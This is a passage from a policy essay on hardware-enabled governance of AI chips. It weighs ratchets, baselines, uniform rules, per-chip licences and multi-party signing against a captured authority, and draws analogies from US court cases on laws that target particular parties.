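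A limit on cluster size does not limit how long the cluster can run. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so 1,000 of them at full speed would need some 19 months to reach 10^26 operations. Faster chips would need less time. Petrie and Aarne consider a similar loophole in a cap on each workload, where an owner could start a "new" job from the saved results of the last one. They suggest making chips wait before accepting outside data. With a cap of 10^26 and a wait of three months, an owner would need ten such restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27. A baseline could include a similar delay, though it would inconvenience ordinary users who move data in and out.

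The other part of the baseline is the list of irrevocably allowed workloads, which a chip would run even in a cluster too large for the small-cluster rule. Because nobody can cancel an approval, the list can only grow. Petrie and colleagues warn that the power to sign approvals needs to be allocated carefully. If any state could approve workloads for its own use, it could free itself from an international ruleset one approval at a time.

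Petrie and Aarne consider a baseline, an irrevocable minimum that partly throttles the chip. Its level is difficult to choose because, as they observe, a generous baseline would leave little room for governance and a meagre one would be almost the same as none. They think states might accept majority decisions more readily with a baseline, because a state that lost a vote on a new ruleset could refuse it and revert to the baseline. But they doubt that a major state would tolerate being unable to do frontier AI research indefinitely, as it would be under the baseline. They also think a baseline would be technically very challenging in early versions of the hardware and might have to come later.

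### Never tighter than now, or never tighter than the baseline

A baseline gives weaker protection than a ratchet. It requires only that every chip always permit at least a fixed minimum, whereas a ratchet requires that a chip permit at least whatever it permitted before. Suppose the baseline allows 10^24 operations per model, and the authority sets the cap to 10^25, then 10^26, then 10^25 again. The last step violates the ratchet but respects the baseline, since 10^25 is still above 10^24.

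In the invented fleet, suppose the baseline allows any work on clusters of up to 1,000 chips, and a faction lets the current ruleset on D's chips lapse. D can split its 50,000-chip cluster into 50 groups of 1,000 and keep serving customers with moderate-sized models, but the groups can no longer train a large model together. With a ratchet and no expiry, D would keep the full cluster and every use of it that the rules already allowed.

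If updates can only loosen limits and this restriction never expires, owners will always be allowed at least what the initial ruleset allowed. How much this protects them depends on how strict that ruleset was. An owner whose chips began with few restrictions is safe in nearly everything it does. If the rules start out strict, as Aarne and Petrie imagine, the guarantee might be no better than a small-cluster baseline, although each exception the authority granted would then be permanent.

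### Loosening the rules for friends

Starting with strict limits also lets a captured authority discriminate without tightening anything. Suppose all five owners begin with a cap of 10^25 operations per model. A faction that favours A signs an update that raises the cap to 10^27 for every chip whose identity key belongs to A, B, C or E. The permitted set grows on 950,000 chips and stays the same on D's 50,000. The update respects the ratchet on every chip, and a chip that combined its old and new rulesets would install it.

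D has lost nothing, but its rivals can now train models with 100 times as much computation. In a competitive industry, that could ruin D as surely as a direct restriction. Making installation voluntary wouldn't help, because installing the update would do nothing for D. The authority could also discriminate through the list of approved workloads, by approving A's models promptly and delaying D's indefinitely.

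Exemptions can do more harm when the general rule is stricter. An exemption that raises one owner's cap to 10^27 would be worthless if everyone had started with that cap. A ratchet needs strict starting limits to be useful for safety, but those limits also let the authority grant favours by exempting chosen owners.

Governments already write broad prohibitions with exceptions for chosen parties. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of US export controls that took effect on 19 November, describes a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the company that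 designed them is "approved" or "authorized". Companies based in some countries, notably Israel, cannot become authorized, and the firm expects immediate disruption for those that do not already have approval. These rules operate through law, not through the chips, and they added restrictions as well as exceptions. But a captured authority could use a ratchet to build the same structure.

A uniform rule prevents this because A cannot raise its own cap without raising D's. A ratchet also stops the authority from tightening the limits on everyone, which uniformity alone would allow. The table compares the combinations for rules that do not expire. It leaves out rules that name nobody but are written to fit one owner.

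| Limits on updates | Can the authority tighten D's limits alone? | Can it tighten everyone's? | Can it loosen everyone's except D's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform rules only | No | Yes | No |
| Ratchet only | No | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No | No |

With both limits in force, the authority can still refuse to loosen the rules for anybody. If A's faction did this to hold D back, A's own 400,000 chips would stay under the same cap. The faction might try to get around this by signing a uniform loosening and giving the file only to A, so the two limits also need some guarantee that updates are published, such as the blockchain proof in Buterin's scheme.

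## The case for keeping targeted powers and open-ended updates

Uniform rules and ratchets would protect owner D from a captured authority, but they would protect D just as well if it had failed a safety audit or sold 10,000 of its chips to a front company. A chip can't detect either of these, so Petrie and colleagues keep discretionary enforcement in their design alongside common rulesets. They also worry about abuse, but would address it mainly by controlling who can use these powers.

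### What a chip cannot see

Smuggling is the best-documented example. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who studies the chip trade at a policy institute, describes the usual method. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. A location check might reveal that a chip has moved, but the chip's workload doesn't identify the buyer.

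Renting is even harder to detect from inside the chip. Some Chinese AI companies rent time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Those chips are in a permitted place and run ordinary training jobs, and the US government objects only to who the customer is.

Malicious use raises a similar difficulty. Someone who uses an AI model to find weaknesses in a computer system may want to repair them or exploit them, and Aarne and Petrie point out that the chip has no reliable way to tell which. A trusted third party could supply the missing context, but the chip would then depend on that party's opinion of the user, giving that party a targeted power too.

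Courts can already punish D for things its chips cannot detect. Petrie and colleagues argue for using flexHEG hardware as well because punishment fails with terrorists, who may not care about it, and with powerful states, which can resist it. Smuggled chips are also out of reach of the country that would impose the fine, but a chip that needs a fresh licence stops working without one, wherever it is.

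### Licences for individual chips

The idea is older than flexHEG. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences to deal with owners who had acquired chips in breach of export controls and users who refused legally required checks. It compared these licences to the keys that unlock paid software.

The narrowest licence that Petrie and colleagues describe approves a single training run. A broader one lets a developer that has passed an audit do very large runs in general, and the broadest covers any use of the chip, which makes it a remote off-switch. In the invented fleet, an authority could let every owner train models with up to 10^26 operations and require a licence above that. If D failed its audit, it would lose only its runs above that limit and could keep serving customers. Under a uniform rule, the authority would have to either lower the cap for all five owners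 or leave D's chips alone.

Targeted control could also give more countries access to chips. Aarne and Petrie note that the United States extended its export restrictions to several countries because it feared that chips sold there would end up in Chinese hands. A seller that could shut off diverted chips would have less reason to refuse a whole country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends considering licences for such exports, with each licence unlocking a set amount of computation. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, a flexHEG co-author argues that chips with built-in guarantees could be sold abroad more widely.

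Other proposals attach more conditions to renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes licences that firmware might add to current chips, with renewal tied to reports of their activity or location. The scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let a regulator or treaty body refuse renewal because of current risk levels, the owner's legal status, or a failure to follow safety rules. Only the last two grounds require a targeted power, because a signal like Buterin's could stop all the chips at once if the risk to everyone had risen.

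Aarne and Petrie also see a use for targeted shutdown between rival states. If each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding licences, a state that was falling behind could use the threat to negotiate a slower pace or a share of the technology. They compare this to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a theory that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and regard licences as the less explosive version. They do not expect states to withhold licences regularly. A uniform rule would weaken the threat, because a state could then shut down its rival's chips only by shutting down its own as well.

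Critics of remote shutdown object mainly to who would control it. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) preferred a fixed limit on how many exported chips can work together, which it considered much narrower and less controversial than licensing. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman calls a proposal for US authorities to track chips and disable them remotely "an enormous transfer of power to one actor" and doubts the rest of the world would accept it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the main objection to remote shutdown as "political, not technical", because many states will reject a single point of leverage.

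These objections apply most to a licence that one government issues alone, and less to a mutual veto. Any licensing authority would still have to decide how much proof it needs before stopping an owner's chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, is under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling to China and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). An authority with per-device licences could stop Megaspeed's chips now, after charges, or after a conviction. Small Wars Journal (2026) described a similar problem with AI models, saying the US government had used a shut-off power against the developer Anthropic without a doctrine for when that is justified.

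### The missing chips problem

Aarne and Petrie's most distinctive argument for licences is about agreements that rely on verification. Suppose states X, Y and Z promise to prove to one another what their AI chips are doing, and Z then reports that 20,000 chips have been lost in transit. If the chips are H100s and Z has really moved them to a secret data centre, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Z has an excuse for producing no evidence about them, and X cannot show that Z is lying.

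Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". It exists because some chips really are lost, so they think that reducing those losses would substantially address it. Alternatively, with licences, the other states would no longer need to know where the chips are. If every chip needs a licence to run, and X can be sure that nobody has issued one for the missing 20,000, Z cannot use those chips, whether they are lost or hidden.

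An all-or-nothing signal cannot shut off hidden chips alone. Under Buterin's scheme, they would keep running on the same weekly signature as everyone else's. Uniform rules do better, because the hidden chips would still block any work the rules forbid. Aarne and Petrie make this point when they compare verification with enforced rules. Licences for individual chips are therefore most useful where the hardware enforces no rules, or where rules cannot be written to cover the conduct that worries the other states.

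### Rules that can become stricter

The flexHEG proposal also calls for updates that can tighten limits, which require no power over individual owners. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can design biological weapons. Governments would need to stop that method on chips already in use, and a ratchet would prevent them from doing so.

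Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, would not rely on inspections to catch new AI abilities. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a weapon and schedule visits accordingly. There is no comparable way to predict when new AI abilities will appear, and a chip carries no physical trace of what it has computed. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also argue that AI could do so much harm that punishing a violation afterwards would be pointless, so the system has to block violations in advance, and the rules have to keep up with new evidence.

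Updates also need to be able to tighten limits to fix mistakes. If the first firmware fails to block a use it was supposed to block, the repair takes that use away from owners. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that with voluntary updates, nobody could force owners to install the repair. They suggest the first versions might need to expire after only a month, so that everyone receives corrections quickly. How much a ratchet would reduce safety overall depends on how often such cases arise.

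### Limiting who signs instead of what they sign

If an update may contain anything, protection has to come from whoever approves it. Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement requires every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign each update. Each member can veto any rule, including one aimed at it. The others also cannot remove a member from the list of signers, because the removal would itself be an update that needs that member's signature.

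This protection makes every new rule depend on the approver least worried about the danger. Aarne and Petrie expect a larger group of approvers to be harder to abuse but slower, and more likely to include someone who sees no need for a proposed rule. They suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

A supermajority rule can prevent single-state vetoes, depending on how votes are divided. If a rule needs seven of ten votes, a state with four votes can block it alone, but a state with three cannot. The other states could then pass a rule that harms the state with three votes, or threaten to do so to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block, which would bring back the veto for the strongest members. However, they also see an advantage in letting the other states overrule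 one that is becoming too powerful. States might agree to that if they were unsure who would be overruled.

Requiring unanimous approval creates another danger when rulesets expire. If the approvers cannot agree on the next ruleset, every chip locks, so any approver can demand concessions by refusing to sign. An approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse all updates and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller group extend the current ruleset. They also suggest that discretionary licences could be valid if any one of several major states signed them, so an owner's chips would be switched off only if all of those states refused.

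Under both remedies, chips keep running if enough signers approve, and the number required determines who can stop them. With three approving states, the possibilities are as follows.

| Signatures needed | Who can keep a chip running | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Any one state, even in secret | Only all three together |
| Two of three | Any two states | Any two states |
| All three | Only all three together | Any one state |

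The first row protects owners best, because a chip in Z keeps running as long as Z signs for it, but Z could also sign for its "missing" chips. The middle row lets X and Y together shut off Z's chips, which Aarne and Petrie recognise as a weakness when there are few approvers. The last row solves the missing chips problem, since X knows that it has not signed, but it lets X switch off every chip in Z. No number of required signatures fixes both problems, because if Z is safe from X and Y acting together, Z must be able to license chips alone.

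Single-signature extensions have the same problem, since a state could secretly issue them for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring chips to prove which version they are running, but note that a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and could not be checked.

### Records of what the signers have done

Verifiable records could ease this conflict, since Z could be free to license its own chips if it had to show every licence it issued. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities should be able to prove to one another how they have used their discretionary powers and, in particular, that nobody has issued a licence for a given device.

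Aarne and Petrie propose a mechanism for updates and extensions that could also work for licences. A guarantee processor would hold each approver's private key, add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed, and keep a record of what it had signed. If Z's device had signed 41 documents and Z showed the others numbers 1 to 41, they would know that Z had not hidden any. The device could also refuse to sign conflicting extensions. This works only if no copy of the key exists outside the device. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

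A public ledger like the one Buterin wants would do a similar job. If chips accepted only licences on the ledger, a missing entry would show that nobody had licensed the device. The ledger could also reveal to rivals how many chips each country was running, unless the entries disguised the devices.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype for approval by several parties. It also lists unsolved questions, including how to choose the signers and what to do when one does not respond.

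### When the signers agree with one another

These safeguards all rely on disagreement among the signing countries. Unanimity stops X and Y from acting against Z, but the three can still agree to act against an owner in a fourth country that has no signature, even if they don't share a view of the danger. X could accept a restriction on a company that Y dislikes in return for a favour elsewhere, and the chips would accept the update just as if it reflected genuine consensus.

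Licences that any one of several states can sign protect more owners, because an owner needs only one state willing to sign. A company that had fallen out with its own government could run its chips on a licence from another state, although its government could still seize the building. If every state refused, the chips would stay off, even if verifiable records embarrassed the states by letting outsiders see that they had refused only that company.

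Aarne and Petrie would add legal protection. States would promise to use the system only against genuine threats to international security, and could write that promise into their laws or constitutions. Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments that came to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology would impose some control anyway, and that a shared system would be more open than the systems they would each build alone. This argument makes shared signing look better than secret national control, but it is not a reason to let the signers target a named owner.

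### Verification without enforcement

Aarne and Petrie see less need for such safeguards if the chips only produce evidence. A government could ask D to prove what its chips had done, but D would know what the request was and could refuse it if it were illegal. The chips would still run whatever D chose. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification adds no directly restrictive power, so there is nothing for a uniform rule or a ratchet to limit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends location checks in the same way, saying the software could not slow or disable a chip even if someone moved it to another country.

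Evidence can still support strict agreements. Petrie and colleagues describe compute accounting, in which an owner accounts for its chips' computing time to show that it ran no forbidden job. Suppose D must prove that it trained no model with more than 10^26 operations in a 30-day month, when its 50,000 chips had 36 million chip-hours available. D supplies signed records for each job and for idle time, and shows that none of the jobs contributed to a forbidden run. If the records cover 35 million chip-hours and the chips are H100s, D could have performed at most about 7 × 10^24 operations in the missing million, far too few for such a run.

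An agreement of this kind depends on threats outside the chip, such as ending sales. Aarne and Petrie use a simple two-player model to estimate when the threat would be enough. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let U be the value of winning the race, c the chance that a race without an agreement ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win. Cheating does not pay as long as

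U × (1 − c) × w < 1.

If U, the value of winning, is 1.5 and c is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. If U is 2, the threshold falls to about 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much states want to win.

Aarne and Petrie think that verification might keep w lower than enforced rules would. If Z stops providing evidence, X can respond immediately because its own chips don't restrict it. Under enforced rules, if Z found a way around the restrictions, X would still be bound by them while Z built up a lead. But a verification agreement could collapse very suddenly, leaving both sides free to use all their computing power for work the agreement had forbidden.

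The claim that verification needs no limit is convincing only if the chips cannot later be made to block work. In the flexHEG design, the same guarantee processor can verify work or block it, depending on its firmware. A captured authority that could install any signed update could therefore add a licence requirement to chips sold only for verification. To prevent this, owners would need either hardware that physically cannot block a job or a ratchet that rules out new restrictions. Nvidia's current plan avoids this problem because its tool only reports, and the company will also visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

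Missing chips also cause the most trouble under verification, because a hidden chip that enforces no rules can be used for anything. Adding licences to solve that problem would bring back the power to switch off an owner's chips. The alternative is to lose fewer chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest registers of every device, random inspections, tamper-resistant cameras and logs of when each chip was switched off. The registers would also help an authority that wanted to single out an owner.

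## Can a chip tell a neutral rule from a targeted one?

If someone else can change the rules that chips enforce, requiring uniform rules protects owner D only when something can detect a rule that breaks the requirement. A rule is uniform in form if every chip runs the same file and the result never depends on whose chip it is. It is uniform in effect if it burdens owners roughly alike. With some care, a chip can enforce uniform form, but it can't measure uniform effect, which depends on who owns which chips and what they do with them.

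### Checking the form

Owners can easily confirm that their chips installed the same file by comparing the hashes each chip already computes at installation. But a file that lists D's 50,000 serial numbers can also be identical on all million chips. The chip therefore also has to ensure that its own identity never changes a rule's result.

The simplest way is to keep identity out of the rule's inputs. A small program that no update can replace would take the measurements, pass the workload w and the shared facts s to the ruleset, and hold back the device facts d.

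A rule could still identify an owner from workload data. The log used to enforce a cap on training computation lists each chip's contribution separately, so a rule that could read the log could search it for D's chips. To prevent this, the fixed program would have to add up the contributions itself and give the rule only the total.

Petrie and colleagues describe other facts that chips might verify, some of which identify an owner almost as well as a serial number does. The records of a training run could include hashes of its exact training data, so a rule could block any run that uses a dataset only D has. Chips might also verify that a developer trained a model to follow a particular "constitution" or "model spec", a document describing how the model should behave. Developers usually write their own, so a rule against one of these documents would usually target a single developer.

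A rule's dates can also be used to target an owner. If D has announced a three-month training run starting in March, the authority could ban very large jobs from March to May. The other owners would face the same ban, but a faction that includes A could warn A to schedule around it.

### A rule that names nobody

Suppose the fixed program passes on only the number of chips working on a job, and the authority signs a rule that blocks jobs on clusters of 40,000 to 60,000 chips. The rule is the same on every chip and uses no identity information. The table compares it with two ordinary caps, using the invented fleet as its owners have built it.

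| Rule | Owners whose clusters it blocks | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Block 40,000 to 60,000 chips | D | 5% |
| Block everything above 40,000 chips | A, B, C, D | 95% |
| Block everything above 100,000 chips | A, B, C | 90% |

The band has some effect on A, B and C. The rule would also block A from running a job on 50,000 of its 400,000 chips, but A could use 61,000 instead with little disruption.

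D has fewer options. It can restart its job on 39,999 chips, which cuts its largest job by 20%. A faction that wanted to do more damage could lower the bottom of the band to 10,000. That would still miss E, whose clusters are all smaller, but would shrink D's clusters to a fifth of their former size. D could also buy 10,001 more chips to get above the band, but the purchase might take months, and the authority would need only a new signature to raise the top of the band to 70,000.

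The example also shows why inspecting the file could not reveal the targeting. In a second fleet, where ten competing owners each have clusters of 50,000 chips, the same file would restrict all ten and might be an honest attempt to manage a technical hazard. A chip that examined only the file would classify it the same way in both fleets and be wrong in one. A rule could even become targeted without an update, if nine of the ten owners expanded their clusters.

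The chip could hold a signed register of owners and their clusters, and compute how much each owner would lose under a proposed rule. Someone would have to compile the register honestly, and the obvious candidate is the authority that the chip is supposed to check. The chip would also need a limit on how unequal the losses can be. Requiring equal losses would reject the last rule in the table, a plain cap on the largest clusters. That cap spares D and E completely, and sparing small owners is usually the purpose of such a cap.

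### The designers' own doubts

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their proposal has "no clear mechanism" to guarantee fully neutral rules. In their example, states vote on updates and one state lacks the votes to block them. The others could pass a ruleset that throttles a type of AI chip or AI model used mainly by that state.

Chip type would be an effective proxy for an owner's country, since export controls already give different countries different hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention countries that are not allowed to buy Nvidia's newest generation. A rule that slowed older chips would affect those countries most, and its sponsors could present it as a security measure aimed at chips with weaker protections.

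Aarne and Petrie see a rule about future rules as one possible exception to their pessimism, though they find neutrality between states hard to define precisely. According to Petrie and colleagues, an enforceable version would need a formal language for writing rules, a definition of each forbidden thing in that language, and a check in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update. The language would have to be general enough to express useful rules and simple enough that people can work out what would count as a backdoor or a kill switch.

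Most of their examples of forbidden things are easier to define than neutrality between states. "Phoning home", for instance, means that a chip refuses to work until it has contacted somebody, which an engineer could define in terms of messages sent and received. Whether a rule gives a state an advantage depends on facts outside the chip, so a better rule language would not by itself solve the problem.

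### Why no checker works for every program

Rules that read identity raise a separate problem. A chip can observe identity, but if an update may contain any program, no automatic checker can always determine whether the program discriminates by owner.

This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It covers questions about what a program does, rather than how it is written. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.

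No checker can correctly decide, for every possible rule, whether it discriminates between owners. For any program X, someone could write a rule that runs X to the end, then blocks owner D's chips and allows everyone else's. If X finishes, the rule discriminates against D. If X runs forever, the rule never gives an answer on anyone's chip, so it treats all owners the same. A perfect checker would therefore reveal whether X finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

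The theorem assumes that programs can run forever. The guarantee processor could stop any rule that took longer than, say, a millisecond, so a checker could in principle try every input. But a 256-bit identity key has about 10^77 possible values, and the workload has many more. No known shortcut works for all programs. For example, a malicious author could write a rule that discriminates only when a job contains the solution to a very hard puzzle, and the checker would have to solve the puzzle to find out whether the rule could ever discriminate.

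Rice's theorem still allows checkers that reject some neutral rules to avoid accepting a targeted one. One could reject every program that contains an instruction to read the device's identity, even if the program would use it harmlessly. The fixed program that withholds identity has the same effect. Another option is to require the authority to attach a mathematical proof that its rule ignores identity. The chip would check each step, which is much easier than finding a proof, and reject any rule that came without one.

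These methods would show whether a rule is neutral in form, but the 40,000-to-60,000 band would pass all of them. The rule never mentions identity, so proving it neutral would take one line.

### A rule language of three numbers

A much smaller rule language would exclude the band as well. Suppose the chip accepted only the smallest kind of update that Petrie and Aarne describe, a change of parameters within a preset range, and that the file contained three numbers:

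| Setting | Lowest value allowed | Highest value allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum operations per model | 10^24 | 10^28 |
| Maximum chips on one job | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Days a chip waits before accepting outside data | 0 | 90 |

The chip checks an update by making six comparisons. The update contains no program, so the chip never has to work out what one would do. An owner can also calculate the worst case before buying anything. D would know that no update could push its clusters below 1,000 chips.

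The language can't express a band because it contains only maximums. A rule that blocks a job also blocks every job at least as large in every measured respect. For example, a limit that stops D's 50,000-chip jobs must also stop 100,000-chip jobs of the same length. So an updater can stop D's job and allow A's only if D's exceeds A's in at least one thing the chip measures.

A rule that meets that condition can still target one owner. The largest owner is the easiest to target, since a limit of 350,000 chips per job would affect only A. A rule could also target D if D did something unusual. Suppose every chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and D trains a single model on all 50,000 of its chips for a year, which takes about 3.2 × 10^27 operations. A trains a different model each month on its 400,000 chips, using about 2.1 × 10^27 operations for each, and B and C use less. A cap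 of 2.5 × 10^27 operations per model would stop D after about nine and a half months and leave the others' plans unchanged.

This would have a downside for A, because the cap would also prevent it from using more than about 36 days of its full fleet's compute on one model. Proxy targeting is still possible in the language, but the faction must accept the same limit and has far fewer proxies to choose from.

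The drawback is that an updater could respond to a new danger only by changing three numbers. Petrie and colleagues want rules that could require safety tests at regular intervals during training, restrict where a finished model may go, or require particular safeguards when a developer deploys it. A file of three numbers can't express any of these rules. If governments learned that one training method was dangerous, they could only lower the caps for every method.

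A fixed menu of conditions would be a compromise. The fixed program might report whether a job uses reinforcement learning, whether it has passed a certain test and how many chips it uses, and an update could combine these facts with "and", "or" and "not". With a short enough menu, a checker could go through every combination. But the authority could still rebuild the band by banning jobs above 40,000 chips and exempting those above 60,000 that have passed the test. It could justify the exemption by claiming that only the biggest operators have proper safety teams. D would still be banned even if it passed the test, because it is too small for the exemption.

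| What an update may contain | Can the chip ensure that identity plays no part? | Can the updater draw a band around D? | Can it respond to a new danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program, with access to identity | Not in general | Yes | Yes |
| Any program, given only filtered measurements | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the measurements reveal the danger |
| Conditions from a fixed menu | Yes | Yes, with a ban and an exemption | Only through items on the menu |
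| Three numbers within bounds | Yes | No | Only by moving a cap |

The last three designs all depend on a fixed measuring program. As with a ratchet, updates must not be able to change how chips count operations, or the authority could make D's type of chip count each operation twice. But a fixed counting method may become misleading as hardware changes, and Petrie and Aarne regard unpatchable flaws as a major downside of restrictions on future rules.

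### How courts handle the same problem

Legislators have long written laws that affect only one party without naming it, and courts have had to decide how to treat them. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993) involved something close to proxy targeting. In 1987 a Santeria church, whose worship includes animal sacrifice, announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida. The city council held an emergency session and then passed several ordinances. One banned "sacrifice", defined as unnecessarily killing an animal in a ritual whose main purpose was not food. The ordinances never named the church or its religion, but they left hunting, fishing, pest control and kosher slaughter legal, so they prohibited almost no killings except Santeria sacrifices.

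The Court struck down the ordinances and rejected the city's argument that judges should look only at the text. "Facial neutrality is not determinative," Justice Kennedy wrote. He treated a law's effect in practice as strong evidence of its aim but cautioned that an unequal effect doesn't always prove targeting.

The Court also compared the ordinances with the city's stated reasons. The ordinances went further than public health required, since they would have banned a sacrifice even in a licensed and inspected slaughterhouse. They also did not cover similar health hazards, such as restaurant garbage and uninspected meat eaten by hunters.

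A reviewer could ask the same questions about the chip rule. If large clusters are dangerous, a ban that ends at 60,000 chips makes no sense, because it exempts A's far larger cluster. But the reviewer has to know the rule's purpose and what else causes the same harm, and the file contains neither.

One of Hialeah's ordinances copied Florida's ban on killing any animal "unnecessarily". The wording looks general, but officials used it to target religious killing by treating nearly every other reason for killing an animal as necessary. A chip rule that required an "approved" safety test would have the same weakness if the authority decided which tests to approve.

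Another ordinance, on where people could slaughter animals, might have looked acceptable alone. The Court considered it with the others because the council had passed it on the same day as one of them and in response to the same church. A chip that checks updates one at a time can't make that connection, so a faction could put the ban and the exemption in separate updates several months apart.

American states have dealt with almost the same bracket trick that D faces. Many state constitutions forbid special laws, which are laws made for one city, company or person where a general law would do. Legislators got around the ban with population brackets. In Miller v. El Paso County (1941), the Texas Supreme Court considered a tax law for counties of 125,000 to 175,000 people that contained a city of at least 90,000. Only El Paso County qualified, and the court struck the law down. Courts typically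 ask whether other places could grow into the bracket and whether population is relevant to the law's purpose. A bracket can pass, because big cities have problems that villages don't.

Some laws openly single out a place or person, for reasons that courts accept. The US Constitution requires certain federal taxes to be uniform throughout the country. An older reading asked only whether a tax applied in the same way wherever the thing taxed was found. *Uniformity Clause*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, points out that a tax on "oil produced in Alaska" would formally pass that test, much as a file with D's serial numbers is the same on every chip.

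In *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a geographically defined exemption from a federal oil tax. Congress had exempted oil from wells north of the Arctic Circle and from others in the far north at least 75 miles from the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. The Court held that a tax need not fall equally on each state, and it accepted that the cold and remoteness gave Congress a reason to treat that oil separately.

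Under the test from the case, judges look for actual discrimination when a law defines its subject by geography, but a definition that mentions no place passes. The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 41* calls this a very large safe harbour for discriminatory taxes, since Congress could, without naming a place, tax oil "whose production might disturb a population of caribou". A chip that checked only whether a rule reads identity would create the same safe harbour for rules that target owners by other traits.

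Nixon v. Administrator of General Services (1977) went further, because the law named one man. After Richard Nixon resigned as president, he made an agreement that would have allowed the destruction of his White House tapes. Congress ordered a federal agency to take custody of his papers and recordings. Nixon argued that this was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without trial. The Supreme Court disagreed and called him "a legitimate class of one", since his materials were the ones in immediate danger. It also looked for evidence that Congress had meant to punish him. A chip that required rules to be uniform in form would reject any rule like this, however good the reason for it.

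Affecting people equally can require treating them differently. In the Hialeah case, Justice Souter used a ban on alcohol to distinguish formal neutrality from substantive neutrality. The ban would apply to everyone but would burden religions that use wine, so substantive neutrality might require exempting them. A uniform cap on chips raises the same problem. To reduce all five owners' computing by the same proportion, the authority would have to give each a different cap, and the chips would have to check who owned them.

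Judges can also consider motive, though they disagree about whether they should. Justice Kennedy cited the council's own meeting, where the council president asked what could be done to stop the church from opening. Only one other justice joined that part of the opinion. Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, objected that it is virtually impossible to determine the single motive of a whole legislature. He would have struck the ordinances down even if every councilman had cared only about animals, because they singled out one religion's practice.

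His approach suits chip rules better in one respect. Reviewers could rarely learn why several governments had agreed on a ruleset, but they could find out whom it would affect from the register of owners and the details of each cluster. A review after the update might come too late. Hialeah passed the last of its ordinances in September 1987, and the Supreme Court struck them down in June 1993. Rulesets with a three-month lifetime would have expired 22 times in between, so a review of a rule's effects would protect D only if it took place before the authority signed.

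## Can owners be singled out without a targeted rule?

A review before signing can protect D from a rule written to single out its clusters, but the reviewer has no control over the file afterwards. The authority can sign a fair rule and leave D too little time to install it. It can also sign a harsher version that only D receives, or leave D's location checks unanswered. Engineers have good defences against late files and separate versions, but weaker ones against unanswered location checks. The government behind the authority can also send police to D's data centre, which nothing inside a chip can prevent.

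### Late delivery

The authority can keep a file from D only if A, B, C and E all keep it secret. Giving A a head start is easier, because only A has to keep the secret. Suppose the authority raises the training cap from 10^26 to 10^27 operations per model, gives A the signed file on 1 March, and publishes it 60 days later. At 2 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, A's 400,000 chips could train a model at the new cap in about two weeks. A could train four before D had permission to start one, and D's 50,000 chips would need almost four months for each.

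Buterin's proof of publication would close this gap, because A's chips would reject the file until it was on the ledger. But the authority could still send A a draft early. Suppose A gets a draft of version 8 in April and tests it for a month, and the authority publishes the file on 29 May, a day before version 7 expires. D then has one day to choose between installing untested firmware on 50,000 chips and letting them stop.

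A waiting period would make this harm the faction too. Chips could refuse any file that had been on the ledger for less than 30 days, which they could check by comparing the date in the signed block header with their own clocks. If the authority published a file a day before expiry, A's chips would stop for 29 days along with D's. But a published security repair shows attackers where the flaw is, and they would have 30 days to exploit it before any chip could install the repair. If chips accepted repairs on shorter notice, a faction would have a reason to describe its rule change as a repair.

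Owners can also gain an advantage by delaying installation. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might quietly hold back an update until everyone else had installed it, and so become the only one able to break the new rules. If a ruleset expires a fixed time after installation, an owner can also keep it longer by installing it late. For example, with a 90-day lifetime, D installs version 7 on 1 March and can use it until 30 May, while A keeps 100,000 new chips in their boxes, installs version 7 on 25 May and can use it until 23 August. A single expiry date for all copies would remove this 85-day difference.

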